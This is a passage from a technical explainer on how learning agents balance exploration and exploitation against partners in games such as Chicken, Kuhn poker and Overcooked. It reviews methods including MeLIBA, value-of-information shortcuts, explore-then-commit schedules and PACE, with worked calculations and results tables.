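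The problem is even harder when the partner forms beliefs of its own. To predict such a partner, the agent has to work out what the partner believes about the agent, which may include what the partner thinks the agent believes, and so on. Programs stop at a fixed depth. Even so, if the agent considers ten models of the partner, each containing ten models of the agent, and so on, three levels produce 1,000 decision problems at the bottom. The cut-off may lose little in practice. Albrecht and Stone report one estimate, fitted to a large set of human games, that people reason roughly one or two levels deep. They also report experiments in rock-paper-scissors and negotiation in which artificial agents gained no significant benefit from going deeper than two levels.

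### Learning the policy with MeLIBA

Zintgraf and colleagues' method, MeLIBA, uses neural networks to approximate both the belief update and the choice of action instead of solving the recursion. It trains the networks on many partners drawn from the prior.

An *encoder* network turns the history of the match into a belief about a few numbers that describe the partner. It gives a mean and a variance for each number, so the belief includes the agent's uncertainty. Some of the numbers represent the partner's permanent character, such as being a two-swerve type. Others represent its temporary state, such as how many swerves it has counted so far. A *decoder* network uses these numbers to predict the partner's future moves. The program is never told the partner's type. During training it has a record of the whole match, so it can compare the predictions with what the partner did and adjust both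 networks. It also penalises large changes in the belief from one round to the next.

A third network, the policy, takes the game state and the belief, including its variances, as input and is trained by reinforcement learning to maximise total reward. In the experiments, the researchers kept the reward signal out of the encoder, partly to test whether predicting the partner's moves was enough to produce a useful belief.

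MeLIBA, trained on 13-round matches of Chicken with no discounting, learned the Bayes-optimal policy. It swerved until the partner swerved and then exploited that partner, each time swerving only as long as necessary before going straight. The numbers representing the partner's permanent character separated the three types after one or two rounds, and those representing temporary state tracked how many swerves had occurred.

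The researchers compared MeLIBA with three other methods. RL² is an earlier meta-RL method in which a network with memory turns the history directly into actions, with no explicit belief and no prediction of the partner's moves. Like MeLIBA, it quickly learned the best policy for Chicken. A version of MeLIBA without the temporary state did worse because its model of the partner could not keep count of swerves. LIOM, a method by Papoudakis and Albrecht, did much worse still. Its policy receives a single random sample from the belief rather than the belief itself.

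Acting on a single sample can lower the agent's payoff, as the five-line table above shows. Suppose that in the two-round match the agent draws one type at random from its belief and treats it as the truth. In round 2 it draws the one-swerve type a third of the time and goes straight, which earns 2 points on average. Otherwise it expects the partner to go straight, so it swerves and earns 1/3 of a point. Its average is 8/9 of a point, instead of the 2 points it would average by always going straight. The agent does worse because a single sample doesn't tell it the odds, which it needs to judge whether a gamble is worth taking.

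LIOM's policy is trained on such samples and can partly compensate for the noise, so this calculation overstates its disadvantage. LIOM also lacked the temporary state and the decoder's memory. Zintgraf and colleagues attribute part of its poor performance to unstable training when the belief has so few numbers. LIOM improved when they gave the belief more numbers, but it still did not solve the game.

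The second game, Treasure Hunt, produced a different ranking. Two players on a 10-by-10 grid collect coloured coins and take them to banks. A player gets 0.1 for picking up a coin, 1 for delivering it to the bank of the right colour, and −1 for delivering it to the wrong one. Two of the possible partners each collect a single colour, and the third alternates between colours. A partner that finds no coin of the colour it wants waits, so the agent's best strategy is to identify that colour and collect the others. Each match is a single episode of 100 moves, so the agent has to adapt within it. The table gives average scores over three training runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

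| Method | Score in Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|
| MeLIBA | 10.1 ± 0.1 |
| MeLIBA without temporary state | 10.0 ± 0.2 |
| LIOM (acts on one sample) | 10.2 ± 0.05 |
| RL² (memory without explicit belief) | 7.7 ± 0.3 |
| One average policy for all partners | 1.3 ± 0.9 |

Acting on a sample made no measurable difference here, while RL² performed much worse. A simple classifier could identify the partner's type accurately from MeLIBA's internal state, but only to some extent from RL²'s. The researchers suggest that in this game the agent's rewards carry little information about the partner's type, so a network trained on rewards alone has trouble learning what to remember. In Chicken, the link between the partner's moves and the agent's rewards is much more direct.

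Neither game tests whether MeLIBA can learn to give up reward for information. In Treasure Hunt, the agent can watch its partner while collecting coins. In 13 rounds of Chicken, if the partners start by going straight, the Bayes-optimal agent earns 35⅔ points, the same as an agent that knows the partner's type in advance, so it loses no points by having to learn the type. The results support keeping an explicit belief, but the experiments used only one match length for each game, so they do not measure how the learned policy changes with the budget.

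### Estimating the value of information

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier looked for shortcuts that a program could compute during play. One was the value-of-information rule, which they adapted from a single-agent method in *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999). The rule takes each action's expected reward and adds the average gain from learning the action's true value. To estimate both, the agent samples a few possible versions of the game from its belief, five in the experiments, and computes the value of every action in each version. In effect, the rule restores the exploration bonus that the exact policy does not need and sets its size to the estimated value of the information.

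Their other shortcut was a one-step lookahead. For each action, the agent considers each possible result, updates its belief, and values the new belief as if it would never learn anything more. Looking several steps ahead would be more accurate but slower. Even one step took up to 25 times as long as the value-of-information rule, though still only half a millisecond per decision.

Both shortcuts were tested in the coordination game with a penalty for mismatching, where each player faced a learner of the same kind. With an average penalty of 20 and a discount factor of 0.95, the one-step lookahead settled on a good match in 14 of 30 runs and on the safe match in the other 16. It was more cautious than the value-of-information rule, which reached a good match in 25 runs. Three rival methods, designed to push players towards the best match, reached it in virtually every run, but they collected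 much less discounted reward than either shortcut because they incurred so many penalties on the way.

The shortcuts did not perform best in every comparison. WoLF-PHC, a general-purpose learning algorithm with no special rule for coordination, reached a good match in all 30 runs. With a discount factor of 0.75, it also earned more than the value-of-information rule.

Another game gave the first player a choice between a safe payoff of 6 and a gamble on coordination. If the first player gambled, the players earned 10 for choosing the same action and lost 10 for choosing different ones. Each action had a small chance of having the opposite of its intended effect. At the lower of two levels of this noise, the gamble was the better choice once the players had learned to coordinate. Agents using the value-of-information rule learned the best policy in 18 of 30 runs with a discount factor of 0.99,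 and in 15 of 30 with a discount factor of 0.75.

In these experiments, the value-of-information rule found the best outcome more often with the longer horizon in all three games: 25 runs against 21 in the coordination game with the smaller penalty, 7 against 3 in the chain of coordinated moves, and 18 against 15 in the gamble. In total, it succeeded in 50 of 90 runs with the longer horizon and 39 of 90 with the shorter one, a difference that could be due to chance.

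The experiments also left out much of what makes a partner different from a slot machine. The general framework allows for partners who react, but the agents in the experiments used *fictitious play*, which assumes that the partner chooses each action with a fixed probability and estimates that probability from past frequencies. An agent with this model cannot plan to accept a loss now in order to change the partner's behaviour later. Suppose such an agent plays Chicken, knows the payoffs and starts with one imaginary observation of each move. Its initial estimate is that the partner will swerve half the time, and going straight has a higher expected payoff than swerving as long as that estimate stays above 1/8. So it goes straight in each of the first six rounds and loses a point every time, because none of the three partner types ever swerves for a player who goes straight.

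### Looking ahead over a mixture of models

*Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) represents the partner's strategy as a finite automaton, which can react to the agent's moves. Tit-for-tat, for example, needs only two states, cooperate and defect, and the other player's last move determines which one it is in. Carmel and Markovitch showed how an agent can find the best strategy against a given automaton and how it can infer an automaton from the partner's behaviour. Because the automaton describes how the partner responds to each move, the best strategy against it can include investment.

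However, an agent with only one model of its partner has no reason to probe. If it assumes tit-for-tat and keeps cooperating, it will see nothing that contradicts its model, because a partner that always cooperates would behave the same way. In the earlier example, where there is a 20 per cent chance that the partner always cooperates, this agent misses an average gain of 6.4 points over 20 rounds.

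In 1997 Carmel and Markovitch added exploration to the model-based agent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model-based agent did better than both non-adaptive agents and reinforcement-learning agents. The following year they replaced the single model with a mixed opponent model, built only from models that fit the partner's past behaviour. Their agent evaluates each action by how much it contributes in the long run to expected reward and to knowledge of the partner's strategy. An action can therefore be worth taking even if it lowers the immediate reward, when the models disagree about how the partner will respond to it.

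This is close to the exact recursion but uses a limited set of models instead of all possible partner types. Carmel and Markovitch describe an efficient algorithm that finds an almost optimal way to explore against a given mixture. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, lookahead exploration did better than the other methods they tried. This near-optimality guarantee applies only to the mixture the agent holds, so if the partner's real strategy is missing from it, the agent may plan its probes well and still misinterpret the partner's responses.

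## How long to explore before switching to exploitation

Because the exact policy is impractical to compute in most games, many programs instead explore for n episodes and then play whatever looks best for the remaining N − n. The only choice in this explore-then-exploit schedule is when to switch. Companies do the same when they test two versions of a website before settling on one.

Settling on the wrong reply loses more reward in a longer match, so the number of exploratory episodes, n, should grow with the total number of episodes, N. But each extra exploratory episode gives up about as much reward as the one before and adds less information, so n should grow more slowly than N.

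### How fast the exploration phase grows

*Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example with 100 patients and two treatments. The standard treatment works half the time, and the new one is equally likely to have any success rate from 0 to 1. The first n patients get the new treatment, and the rest get whichever treatment looks better at that point.

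With perfect knowledge, doctors would cure 5/8 of patients on average. In the trial they cure 1/2, so each trial patient costs 1/8 of a cure. The trial can also lead to the wrong choice, mainly when the new treatment's true rate is within about 1/√n of one half. The chance of this is proportional to 1/√n, and so is the harm to each later patient, so the expected loss per later patient is proportional to 1/n. In this example it is about 1/(8n). For a population of N, the total loss is therefore roughly

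n/8 + N/(8n),

which is smallest when n = √N. That gives a trial of 10 patients out of 100, and an exact calculation gives 9. For 10,000 patients the formula gives 100. Stallard and colleagues prove that the best trial size grows as √N for a wide range of outcomes and priors, once N is large.

The rate depends on what the agent knows at the start. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, analyse two options whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and whose averages differ by Δ. Suppose the agent knows Δ but not which option is better. After it has tried each option n times, its chance of choosing the wrong one falls roughly as e^(−nΔ²/4). A small increase in n can therefore offset a large increase in N, and the best number of tries per option grows only as 4 log(N)/Δ².

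An agent that knows neither the gap nor a prior can prepare for the worst case, in which the gap is just small enough to be hard to detect. A wrong choice then loses about 1/√n in every later episode, so the total loss is roughly n + N/√n, and the best n grows as N^(2/3). For K options with average rewards between 0 and 1, *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) gives a schedule of (N/K)^(2/3) × (log N)^(1/3) tries per option.

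The table shows how many exploration episodes these formulas give. The three problems differ, so the rows are best compared by how fast these numbers grow.

| What the agent knows at the start | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options with a known gap of 0.5 | 24 | 78 | 142 |
| One known option, and a prior over the other | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| Two options with an unknown gap and no prior | 45 | 240 | 1,226 |

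In every row, the exploration phase gets longer while its share of the budget shrinks. In the last row, the share falls from 45 to 12 per cent.

When exploration has a fixed cost, the best length of exploration can be zero if there are few episodes. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* gives a numerical example in which costs include a fixed $1 million. The best trial size is zero for populations below about 3,000 and grows roughly as the square root of the population above that.

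All these results assume that average rewards stay fixed, so they do not apply to partners who react.

### What the agent loses by committing

An agent that commits to one option cannot switch if later results are disappointing. Garivier and colleagues measured the effect of committing by *regret*, the expected shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. When the gap Δ between the options is known and the budget of N episodes is very long, the best fixed-length exploration schedule has a regret of about 4 log(N)/Δ. Stopping exploration as soon as the evidence is strong enough cuts this to a quarter, and never having to commit halves it again.

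When the gap between the options is unknown, no fixed exploration length achieves regret that grows only as log N. A schedule that stops exploring according to the evidence does, but it has twice the regret of a program that keeps mixing exploration and exploitation. This factor of two depends on the agent alternating between the options while it explores. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) points out that if the agent could explore in any way it liked, a program that never commits to one option would also count as an explore-then-exploit schedule.

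Kock, Preinerstorfer and Veliyev (2018) show in *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* that if an agent sets the length of exploration in advance, its worst-case regret grows at least as N^(2/3). If it uses the same length for every N, this regret grows in proportion to N, because the chance of a wrong choice stays the same however many episodes that choice affects. Garivier and colleagues show that an agent can keep worst-case regret to about √N by using the evidence it has gathered to decide when to stop exploring.

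A fixed schedule also requires the agent to know N at the start, which Seldin (2025) counts as a drawback in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes an agent that avoids this requirement by spreading its exploration over the whole match, so that by episode t it has explored about t^(2/3) times. This gives the same worst-case guarantee at every point in the match.

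### The switching point in Kuhn poker

Hoehn and colleagues tested explore-then-exploit schedules in Kuhn poker against six opponents with fixed strategies, one chosen at random from each of the six regions of player 2's strategy space. The learner was player 1 and had to estimate how often player 2 calls with a Queen and how often player 2 bluffs with a Jack, starting from a guess of 50 per cent for both.

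Up to hand t, the learner explored with a "balanced" strategy designed to force as many showdowns as possible. The learner always bet with a Jack, always called with a Queen, and bet with a King half the time. After hand t, it stopped learning and played the best reply to its estimates. The results are averages over 8,000 trials.

The learner needed about 200 hands of exploration to come close to the maximum winning rate against an opponent who calls with a Queen 17 per cent of the time and bluffs with a Jack 20 per cent of the time. It generally needed several hundred against the other opponents. A second learner, which built no model of the opponent, tried out seven ready-made strategies and increasingly favoured those that had won. It had still not reached the maximum after 900 hands. Full exploitation is therefore unrealistic in a match of 50 or 100 hands, even in this tiny game. Partial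 exploitation is much quicker, and learning usually did better than the equilibrium strategy after as few as 50 hands.

Hoehn and colleagues then plotted total winnings against the switching hand for matches of 50, 100, 200 and 400 hands. The curves were fairly flat near their peaks, and their high regions overlapped. They concluded that switching at hand 50 gives close to the best total for all four lengths and works well against all six opponents.

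### Does a switch at hand 50 suit every match?

A learner that switches to exploitation at hand 50 of a 50-hand match never uses what it has learned, but its result can still look good because of the payoffs in Kuhn poker. The table gives player 1's average winnings per hand, in chips, against the six opponents. The middle column assumes that player 1 exploits its first guess without exploring, splitting its play equally between the two replies tied for best.

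| How often player 2 calls with a Queen / bluffs with a Jack | Balanced exploration | Exploiting the first guess | Best reply to the true strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% / 20% | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| 25% / 17% | −0.06 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 25% / 67% | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| 50% / 29% | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| 67% / 40% | −0.18 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 75% / 80% | −0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The first row is the opponent in the published plot. Over 50 hands, player 1 loses about 1 chip by exploring throughout and about 5 by exploiting the first guess. Exploring to the end is reasonable here only because the exploratory strategy happens to do well against someone who rarely calls, and what player 1 learns doesn't affect the result.

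Against the last three opponents, exploring for all 50 hands is worse than never exploring. The difference is largest against the player who calls 75 per cent of the time and bluffs 80 per cent. Against that player, exploring loses 5.6 chips in 50 hands, while exploiting the first guess wins 4.8.

Longer matches barely make exploring more worthwhile against this opponent. In a 200-hand match, player 1 wins about 19 chips without exploring. If it explores for 50 hands, it wins at most 9.4, even if it then knows the opponent's strategy perfectly. Player 1 earns almost the maximum by acting on its first guess, so better information adds only about 0.004 chips per hand. At that rate, it would take about 2,500 hands to recover the loss from exploring. This is the case described earlier, in which information hardly changes the agent's decision.

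Hoehn and colleagues published a longer version of the study in 2009. In its online appendix, which includes plots for more opponents, they are more cautious. They note "a good deal of variation" but still consider a switch at around hand 50 reasonable over these match lengths. They also report that in 200-hand matches it is best to skip learning altogether against two opponents, those in the last two rows of the table. Switching at around hand 50 may therefore be a fair compromise for someone who knows neither the opponent nor the length of the match, but it is not close to the best choice in every case.

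*The Effectiveness of Opponent Modelling in a Small Imperfect Information Game* (Hoehn, 2006) examined match length using random opponents who were all equally exploitable. The learner that estimates the opponent's strategy did best when it explored for about one-eighth of the match, while the learner that tries out ready-made strategies did best with about one-quarter. If the match length is unknown, Hoehn suggests switching near hand 25 for the first learner and near hand 50 for the second, but only in matches longer than 50 hands. Even with the best switching point, the first learner made no profit in matches of 100 hands or fewer, and the second made none in matches of 400 or fewer.

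In Hoehn's results, the best share of a match to spend exploring stays constant as matches get longer, whereas in the bandit results it shrinks. This may be because the bandit results describe the limit of very large N, while Hoehn's longest matches had only about 900 hands. The best hand to switch on is also hard to measure because winnings change little around it, so a little noise can move the estimate a long way.

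### Weak and strong priors

The learner's prior affects how long it needs to explore. Hoehn and colleagues gave the learner either a weak prior, equivalent to two imaginary observations of the opponent, or a strong one, equivalent to 20. They also compared a default guess of 50 per cent for both of the opponent's habits with a bad guess, further from the opponent's real strategy. In the original study, the weak priors clearly did better, and the strong bad prior did worst.

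A rough calculation shows how much a strong prior can slow the learner down. Player 1 should bluff with a Jack if player 2 calls with a Queen less than a third of the time. Suppose player 2 calls 17 per cent of the time and the learner initially guesses 50 per cent. If the observations match the true rate, the estimate falls below one third after 3 observations with a weak prior and after 21 with a strong one. During balanced exploration, player 2 faces this decision in about a quarter of hands, so the learner needs about 12 hands with the weak prior and more than 80 with the strong one, which is most of a 100-hand match.

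In the later appendix, a weak bad prior often beat a strong default one, but not against the opponent who calls 67 per cent of the time and bluffs 40 per cent of the time. This is probably because the default guess already points to a good reply to this opponent, while a few unlucky observations can push a weakly held estimate of its bluffing rate below one third, the point at which player 1 should change how it plays a Queen.

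### Exploring with a guaranteed result

Balanced exploration can lose a lot of chips, as the table of opponents shows. Player 1 can limit the loss by exploring instead with one of the equilibrium strategies, which are the safe strategies described earlier. Each loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against all six opponents. The strategies differ in γ, a number between 0 and 1: player 1 bets with a King with probability γ, bluffs with a Jack with probability γ/3, and calls with a Queen with probability (1 + γ)/3.

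These strategies guarantee player 1 the same result, but those with a higher γ reveal more about player 2. Player 1 sees how player 2 responds to a bet when holding a Queen in 2γ/9 of hands. That is two hands in nine when γ = 1, one in 18 when γ = 0.25, and none when γ = 0, where player 1 never bets. With a higher γ, player 1 also calls more often with a Queen and so sees more bluffs.

In the 2005 experiments, equilibrium strategies with γ above 0.7 gave higher total winnings across all the opponents tested. In the appendix, γ = 1 was the most reliable choice, while the results for γ = 0 varied widely between opponents. Fifty hands of equilibrium play lose 2.8 chips on average, while fifty hands of balanced exploration lose 9 against the opponent who calls 67 per cent of the time. But balanced exploration loses fewer chips against some opponents, such as the one in the published plot, and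 it reveals more about them. In the appendix, balanced exploration gave the better result against three of the six opponents, and equilibrium exploration against the other three.

Even safe exploration forgoes what the agent could gain by exploiting its current belief. It also requires a game with several equilibrium strategies. Player 2 in Kuhn poker has only one, so a learner in that seat cannot choose a more informative one. In the appendix, balanced exploration beat equilibrium exploration against all four opponents tested from that seat. Against one of them, a learner that explored with the equilibrium strategy and then exploited did worse than one that played the equilibrium strategy for the whole match. The researchers also doubt that a single equilibrium strategy will be the most informative in more complex forms of poker.

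### When the agent must also learn the payoffs

In the Kuhn poker experiments, the learner knows the rules and payoffs. In *Exploitation by Exploration*, Sykulski, Adams and Jennings study two-player games in which each player has two actions and neither knows what any combination pays, so the players learn from noisy rewards. Throughout the match, the exploring player has a constant probability ε of choosing the action that looks worse, rather than switching to exploitation at a set point. The researchers simulated 50-round matches to find the ε that earned the most against an opponent that never explores.

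One of the games studied was matching pennies, in which the exploring player wins a point if both players choose the same action and loses one otherwise. If both players estimate the payoff of each combination of actions and use fictitious play, the explorer wins more points than it loses on average at any ε between 0 and 0.5. The best ε was surprisingly high, and it was higher when rewards were less noisy, even though less noise makes the payoffs easier to learn.

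Exploration also affects the opponent. An opponent who always loses with one action will soon try the other. If the explorer sometimes chooses the action that looks worse, the opponent wins often enough to stay with a predictable action. When rewards are less noisy, the opponent notices its losses sooner, so the explorer has to let it win more often. Much of this apparent exploration therefore serves to keep the opponent predictable, and it remains worthwhile even after the explorer has learned the payoffs.

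In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the best ε was 0 for players who tracked both players' actions and about 0.1 for players who tracked only their own. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so the explorer cannot keep a competent opponent cooperating by mixing its actions.

In this game, a lack of exploration could help both players. In Sykulski and colleagues' version, each player loses 1 point per round when both defect and gains 1 point when both cooperate. Two players who use fictitious play and know the payoffs always defect. When they had to learn from slightly noisy rewards and did not explore, some pairs wrongly concluded that cooperation was the better action and kept cooperating, because they did not try defection often enough to discover their mistake. This raised the average result from −1 to −0.01 points per round.

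## What agents learn when trained for short and long budgets

In the Kuhn poker experiments, researchers decided when the learner should stop exploring. In meta-RL, they instead choose the *training horizon*, the number of episodes over which training adds up rewards. If the break-even argument is right, agents trained for short matches should exploit from the start, while agents trained for long ones should give up some early reward to explore.

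### A threshold between learning and not learning

Lange and Sprekeler tested this idea on a two-armed bandit in which the agent makes N pulls. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The uncertain arm has an average reward μ, which stays the same for all N pulls but is drawn anew for each task from a normal distribution with a mean of −1. The standard deviation of this distribution is the *spread*, and the standard deviation of single rewards around μ is the *noise*.

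The agent pulls the uncertain arm n times and then estimates μ. For the remaining N − n pulls, it plays the uncertain arm if the estimate, μ̂, is above 0 and the safe arm otherwise. Its expected total is

−n + (N − n) × E[μ × P(μ̂ > 0)],

and the best number of exploratory pulls is the n that makes this largest. The first term is the loss from exploring, which averages one point per pull. The second is the benefit in the remaining pulls. The estimate combines the prior with the average payout so far, r̄:

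μ̂ = (n r̄/noise² − 1/spread²) / (n/noise² + 1/spread²).

With a spread of 1, the uncertain arm is better than the safe one in about 16 per cent of tasks. The table shows the expected total when the noise is 2.

| Exploratory pulls | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 100 | 0 | −0.80 | −1.04 | −1.25 | −1.59 | −2.05 | −2.62 |
| N = 164 | 0 | −0.68 | −0.42 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.06 | −0.32 |
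| N = 200 | 0 | −0.61 | −0.07 | +0.55 | +0.93 | +1.05 | +0.97 |

An agent with 163 pulls should never pull the uncertain arm, but an agent with 164 should pull it four times. The best number of exploratory pulls then rises slowly, reaching 17 for an agent with 1,000 pulls. It jumps from zero to four because one noisy payout is seldom high enough to overturn the agent's belief that the arm is bad. With 164 pulls, a single exploratory pull loses 1 point and recovers only 0.32. Several exploratory pulls can overturn that belief often enough to be worthwhile, but only if enough pulls remain afterwards.

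Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on the task as well as the budget. If the noise falls from 2 to 1, exploring becomes worthwhile at 41 pulls instead of 164. If the spread falls from 1 to 0.5, the uncertain arm is better in only 2 per cent of tasks, and the agent would need at least 237 pulls for exploring to be worthwhile, even if one pull revealed everything about that arm. Not learning can therefore be best either because the uncertain arm is almost never better, or because it may well be better but the agent can't find out in time.

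This plan, which Lange and Sprekeler call Bayes-optimal, is the best only among plans that fix the number of exploratory pulls in advance. An agent that could stop exploring after a few bad payouts would risk less by exploring, so in this example it would explore at some budgets shorter than 164.

### What the trained networks did

Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² agents, the networks with memory described earlier, on many combinations of spread and noise and for several budgets. At each pull, the network received its previous action, the previous payout and a clock. The researchers counted exploratory pulls by testing the agents on tasks where the uncertain arm always averaged −1, so every pull of it gave up reward. The agents' exploration matched the theory. Agents trained on some combinations explored and learned, while those trained on others always chose the safe arm, and the boundary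 between the two moved with the budget as the formula predicts.

Close to the boundary, the strategy a network learned depended on its random starting values. The researchers trained 1,000 networks that differed only in these values, on a task with 100 pulls where learning was slightly better than not learning. Some never pulled the uncertain arm, while the rest explored by widely varying amounts. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 learned similar strategies.

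The row for N = 164 in the table suggests why. Never exploring earns 0 and four exploratory pulls earn 0.02, but one, two or three pulls earn less than 0. Training improves a network in small steps, so a network that has stopped exploring would have to earn less before it could earn more. Averages over several training runs can hide this split, and Lange and Sprekeler warn against interpreting them as if every network had learned the same strategy.

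Their second experiment used a 6-by-6 maze with three hidden rewards. The smallest was always in the same place. The medium reward could be in any of 5 places and the largest, further away, in any of 11. The agent collected any reward it reached and then returned to the start. The budget here was the number of moves allowed in one run through the maze.

Agents trained for short runs repeatedly walked to the small reward. Agents trained for longer runs first searched for the medium reward, and those trained for the longest runs searched for the largest. After finding the largest reward, an agent took a more direct route to it on later trips. When too few moves remained for another trip, it went to the small reward instead.

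This study uses a bandit in place of a partner. A bandit is a fair model of a partner who follows a fixed strategy and whose response is always visible, but not of one who retaliates or who folds without showing their cards.

### PACE

Ma and colleagues studied the same question for agents that interact with a partner. Their method, PACE, uses the meta-RL training described earlier and adds a reward for identifying the partner.

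The agent's memory is a *context encoder*. One network, f, turns each pair of observation and action into a list of numbers. The program averages these lists over the moves in each episode and then over the episodes, and a second network, g, turns the result into a summary, z:

z = g(average over episodes of the average over moves of f(observation, action)).

The policy chooses each action from the current observation and z, the encoder's averaged summary of the history. Averaging lets the encoder accept a history of any length, but it discards the order of events and the number of episodes played. In Kuhn poker, the observation contains only the stage of the hand, the agent's card and, after a showdown, the opponent's card. So a PACE agent, unlike Lange and Sprekeler's networks, has no direct measure of elapsed time. It can explore less as evidence accumulates, but it cannot directly tell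 when it is playing the last hand.

A third network, the identifier, takes z and estimates the probability that each partner in the training pool is the current one. The exploration reward at each move is the probability the identifier gives to the actual partner. This reward is highest when the history clearly distinguishes that partner from the others, so it encourages the agent to seek out situations that reveal which partner it has. Training the identifier also improves the encoder, because the two are trained together.

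In information theory, the aim is to maximise the *mutual information* between the partner's identity, ψ, and the history, C:

I(ψ; C) = H(ψ) − H(ψ | C).

H(ψ), the uncertainty about the partner before play, depends only on the pool. The agent can reduce only H(ψ | C), the uncertainty that remains after it has seen the history.

PACE's exploration reward, unlike the value of information, also counts information that changes no decision. The 40 training opponents in Kuhn poker are spread over a strategy space with only six different best replies, yet the agent receives more reward for telling apart two opponents even when the same reply is best against both. Ma and colleagues limit this distortion by reducing the weight of the exploration reward to zero by the end of training. In Kuhn poker, the weight starts at 0.01 and reaches zero after 4 million of the 5 million training steps. The agent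 receives no exploration reward at test time because the reward depends on the partner's identity, which is then unknown.

### Results in three games

The three test games differ in what the agent must do to learn about its partners.

In Kuhn poker, the agent has to reach a showdown. Each test lasted 100 hands, against 10 opponents who were not in the training pool.

In PO-Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen divided by a counter. The agent prepares dishes on one side and its partner serves them from the other. Each partner wants one of nine recipes and ignores all other ingredients and dishes, so it often stands still and reveals little. A wall also hides the lower half of the kitchen. The agent can walk round to watch the partner there, but it earns nothing for the walk itself. Each match has five episodes of dozens of moves each.

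In Predator-Prey-W, the agent and another predator chase two prey. The agent must work out which prey the other predator prefers and follow the remaining one. It can see only a short distance unless it goes to a watchtower, which again earns no reward. These matches also have five episodes.

The table compares PACE with the best of five rival methods in each game and with the best replies to partners whose strategies are known.

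| Game and measure | Best rival | PACE | Best reply to a known partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, chips per hand | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| PO-Overcooked, success rate | 0.111 | 0.553 | 1.0 |
| Predator-Prey-W, reward | −4.34 | −3.93 | −2.82 |

PACE had the largest advantage in PO-Overcooked, where an agent gets very little information unless it looks for it. One rival, GSCU, builds a model of the partner but plays a cautious all-purpose strategy when that model is uncertain. This strategy rarely produced the dish the partner wanted, so the partner stood still and GSCU got almost no data for its model.

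Ma and colleagues also reduced the number of recipes among the 18 training partners from nine to six, four and two, and success with the same test partners fell from 0.553 to 0.486, 0.392 and 0.193. An agent is unlikely to probe for preferences it has never encountered. In a small trial with 10 people and 54 matches, PACE succeeded 50 per cent of the time and a rival method 7 per cent, so what PACE learned from rule-based partners carried over to humans in this kitchen.

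In Kuhn poker, PACE played more aggressively in the first 10 hands, which reached a showdown about 64 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues interpret this as deliberate exploration at a short-term loss. A rival method, LILI, stayed at about 60 per cent for all 100 hands. The gap is less than half a showdown in ten hands, so it is modest evidence. The showdown rate also doesn't measure how much each showdown reveals. For example, if both players pass and player 2 shows a Queen, player 1 learns nothing about the opponent's habits, because every opponent in the pool passes with a Queen in that position.

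### Training for 20, 50, 100 and 150 hands

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of the budget by training Kuhn poker agents for matches of 20, 50, 100 and 150 hands and testing each agent at all four lengths. The table gives average winnings in chips per hand.

| Test horizon | Trained for 20 | Trained for 50 | Trained for 100 | Trained for 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hands | 0.029 ± 0.001 | 0.024 ± 0.003 | 0.022 ± 0.003 | 0.018 ± 0.004 |
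| 50 hands | 0.039 ± 0.001 | 0.040 ± 0.003 | 0.040 ± 0.004 | 0.038 ± 0.002 |
| 100 hands | 0.044 ± 0.003 | 0.047 ± 0.003 | 0.049 ± 0.003 | 0.048 ± 0.002 |
| 150 hands | 0.046 ± 0.004 | 0.050 ± 0.002 | 0.053 ± 0.004 | 0.053 ± 0.002 |

The pattern is clearest between the agents with the shortest and longest training horizons, 20 and 150 hands. Over 20 hands, the 20-hand agent wins 0.58 chips in total and the 150-hand agent wins 0.36. Over 150 hands, the 20-hand agent wins 6.9 and the 150-hand agent wins 7.95.

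The agents have no clock and no information about how long the test will last, so the rows can be read as stages of the same match. The agent trained for 150 hands is still about 0.05 chips behind after 50 hands but 0.4 ahead after 100. It makes up for its slower start a little after hand 50. That point estimates the break-even budget for its whole way of opening a match, rather than for a single probe.

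Ma and colleagues conclude that the agent with the matching training horizon always has the highest average return, but this is true only if ties count. At 50 hands, the agents trained for 50 and for 100 both win 0.040, and at 150 hands, the agents trained for 100 and for 150 both win 0.053. At 100 hands, the matching agent leads by 0.001, much less than the reported ± figure. It has a clear lead only at 20 hands. In the main experiments, the ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs, and with so few runs a difference of 0.001 or 0.002 could easily be chance.

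There is therefore good evidence that an agent trained for 20 hands plays differently from one trained for 150, and that each does better than the other at the length it was trained for. The steady fall in winnings from left to right in the first row also supports this. But there is no good evidence that an agent needs to train for exactly the right number of hands, since training for 50, 100 or 150 hands makes little difference in any match of 50 hands or more.

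Discounting may explain some of this similarity. In training, PACE multiplies each reward by 0.99 for every move since the start of the match. Player 1 makes one or two moves per hand. Even at one move per hand, matches of 20, 50, 100 and 150 hands carry only as much weight as about 18, 40, 63 and 78 undiscounted hands. Training for 150 hands instead of 100 therefore adds the weight of only about 15 undiscounted hands.

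Differences in practice could also explain these results, without any deliberate sacrifice. An agent trained on 150-hand matches gets only 13 per cent of its training on the first 20 hands, while an agent trained on 20-hand matches gets all of it there, so the 150-hand agent may have had less practice at opening a match. The 20-hand agent has never had a longer history to work with, which could explain its weaker play later on. Showdown rates for each training horizon would help to distinguish lack of practice from deliberate probing, but Ma and colleagues report only the returns.

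The exploration reward also favours earlier probing in longer matches. If the agent identifies its opponent in hand 5, it collects a higher exploration reward in every later hand, and a 150-hand match has far more of those hands. The standard training schedule removes this reward for the last fifth of training, but an agent that learned to probe because of it may keep doing so.

### Which part of the training produces exploration

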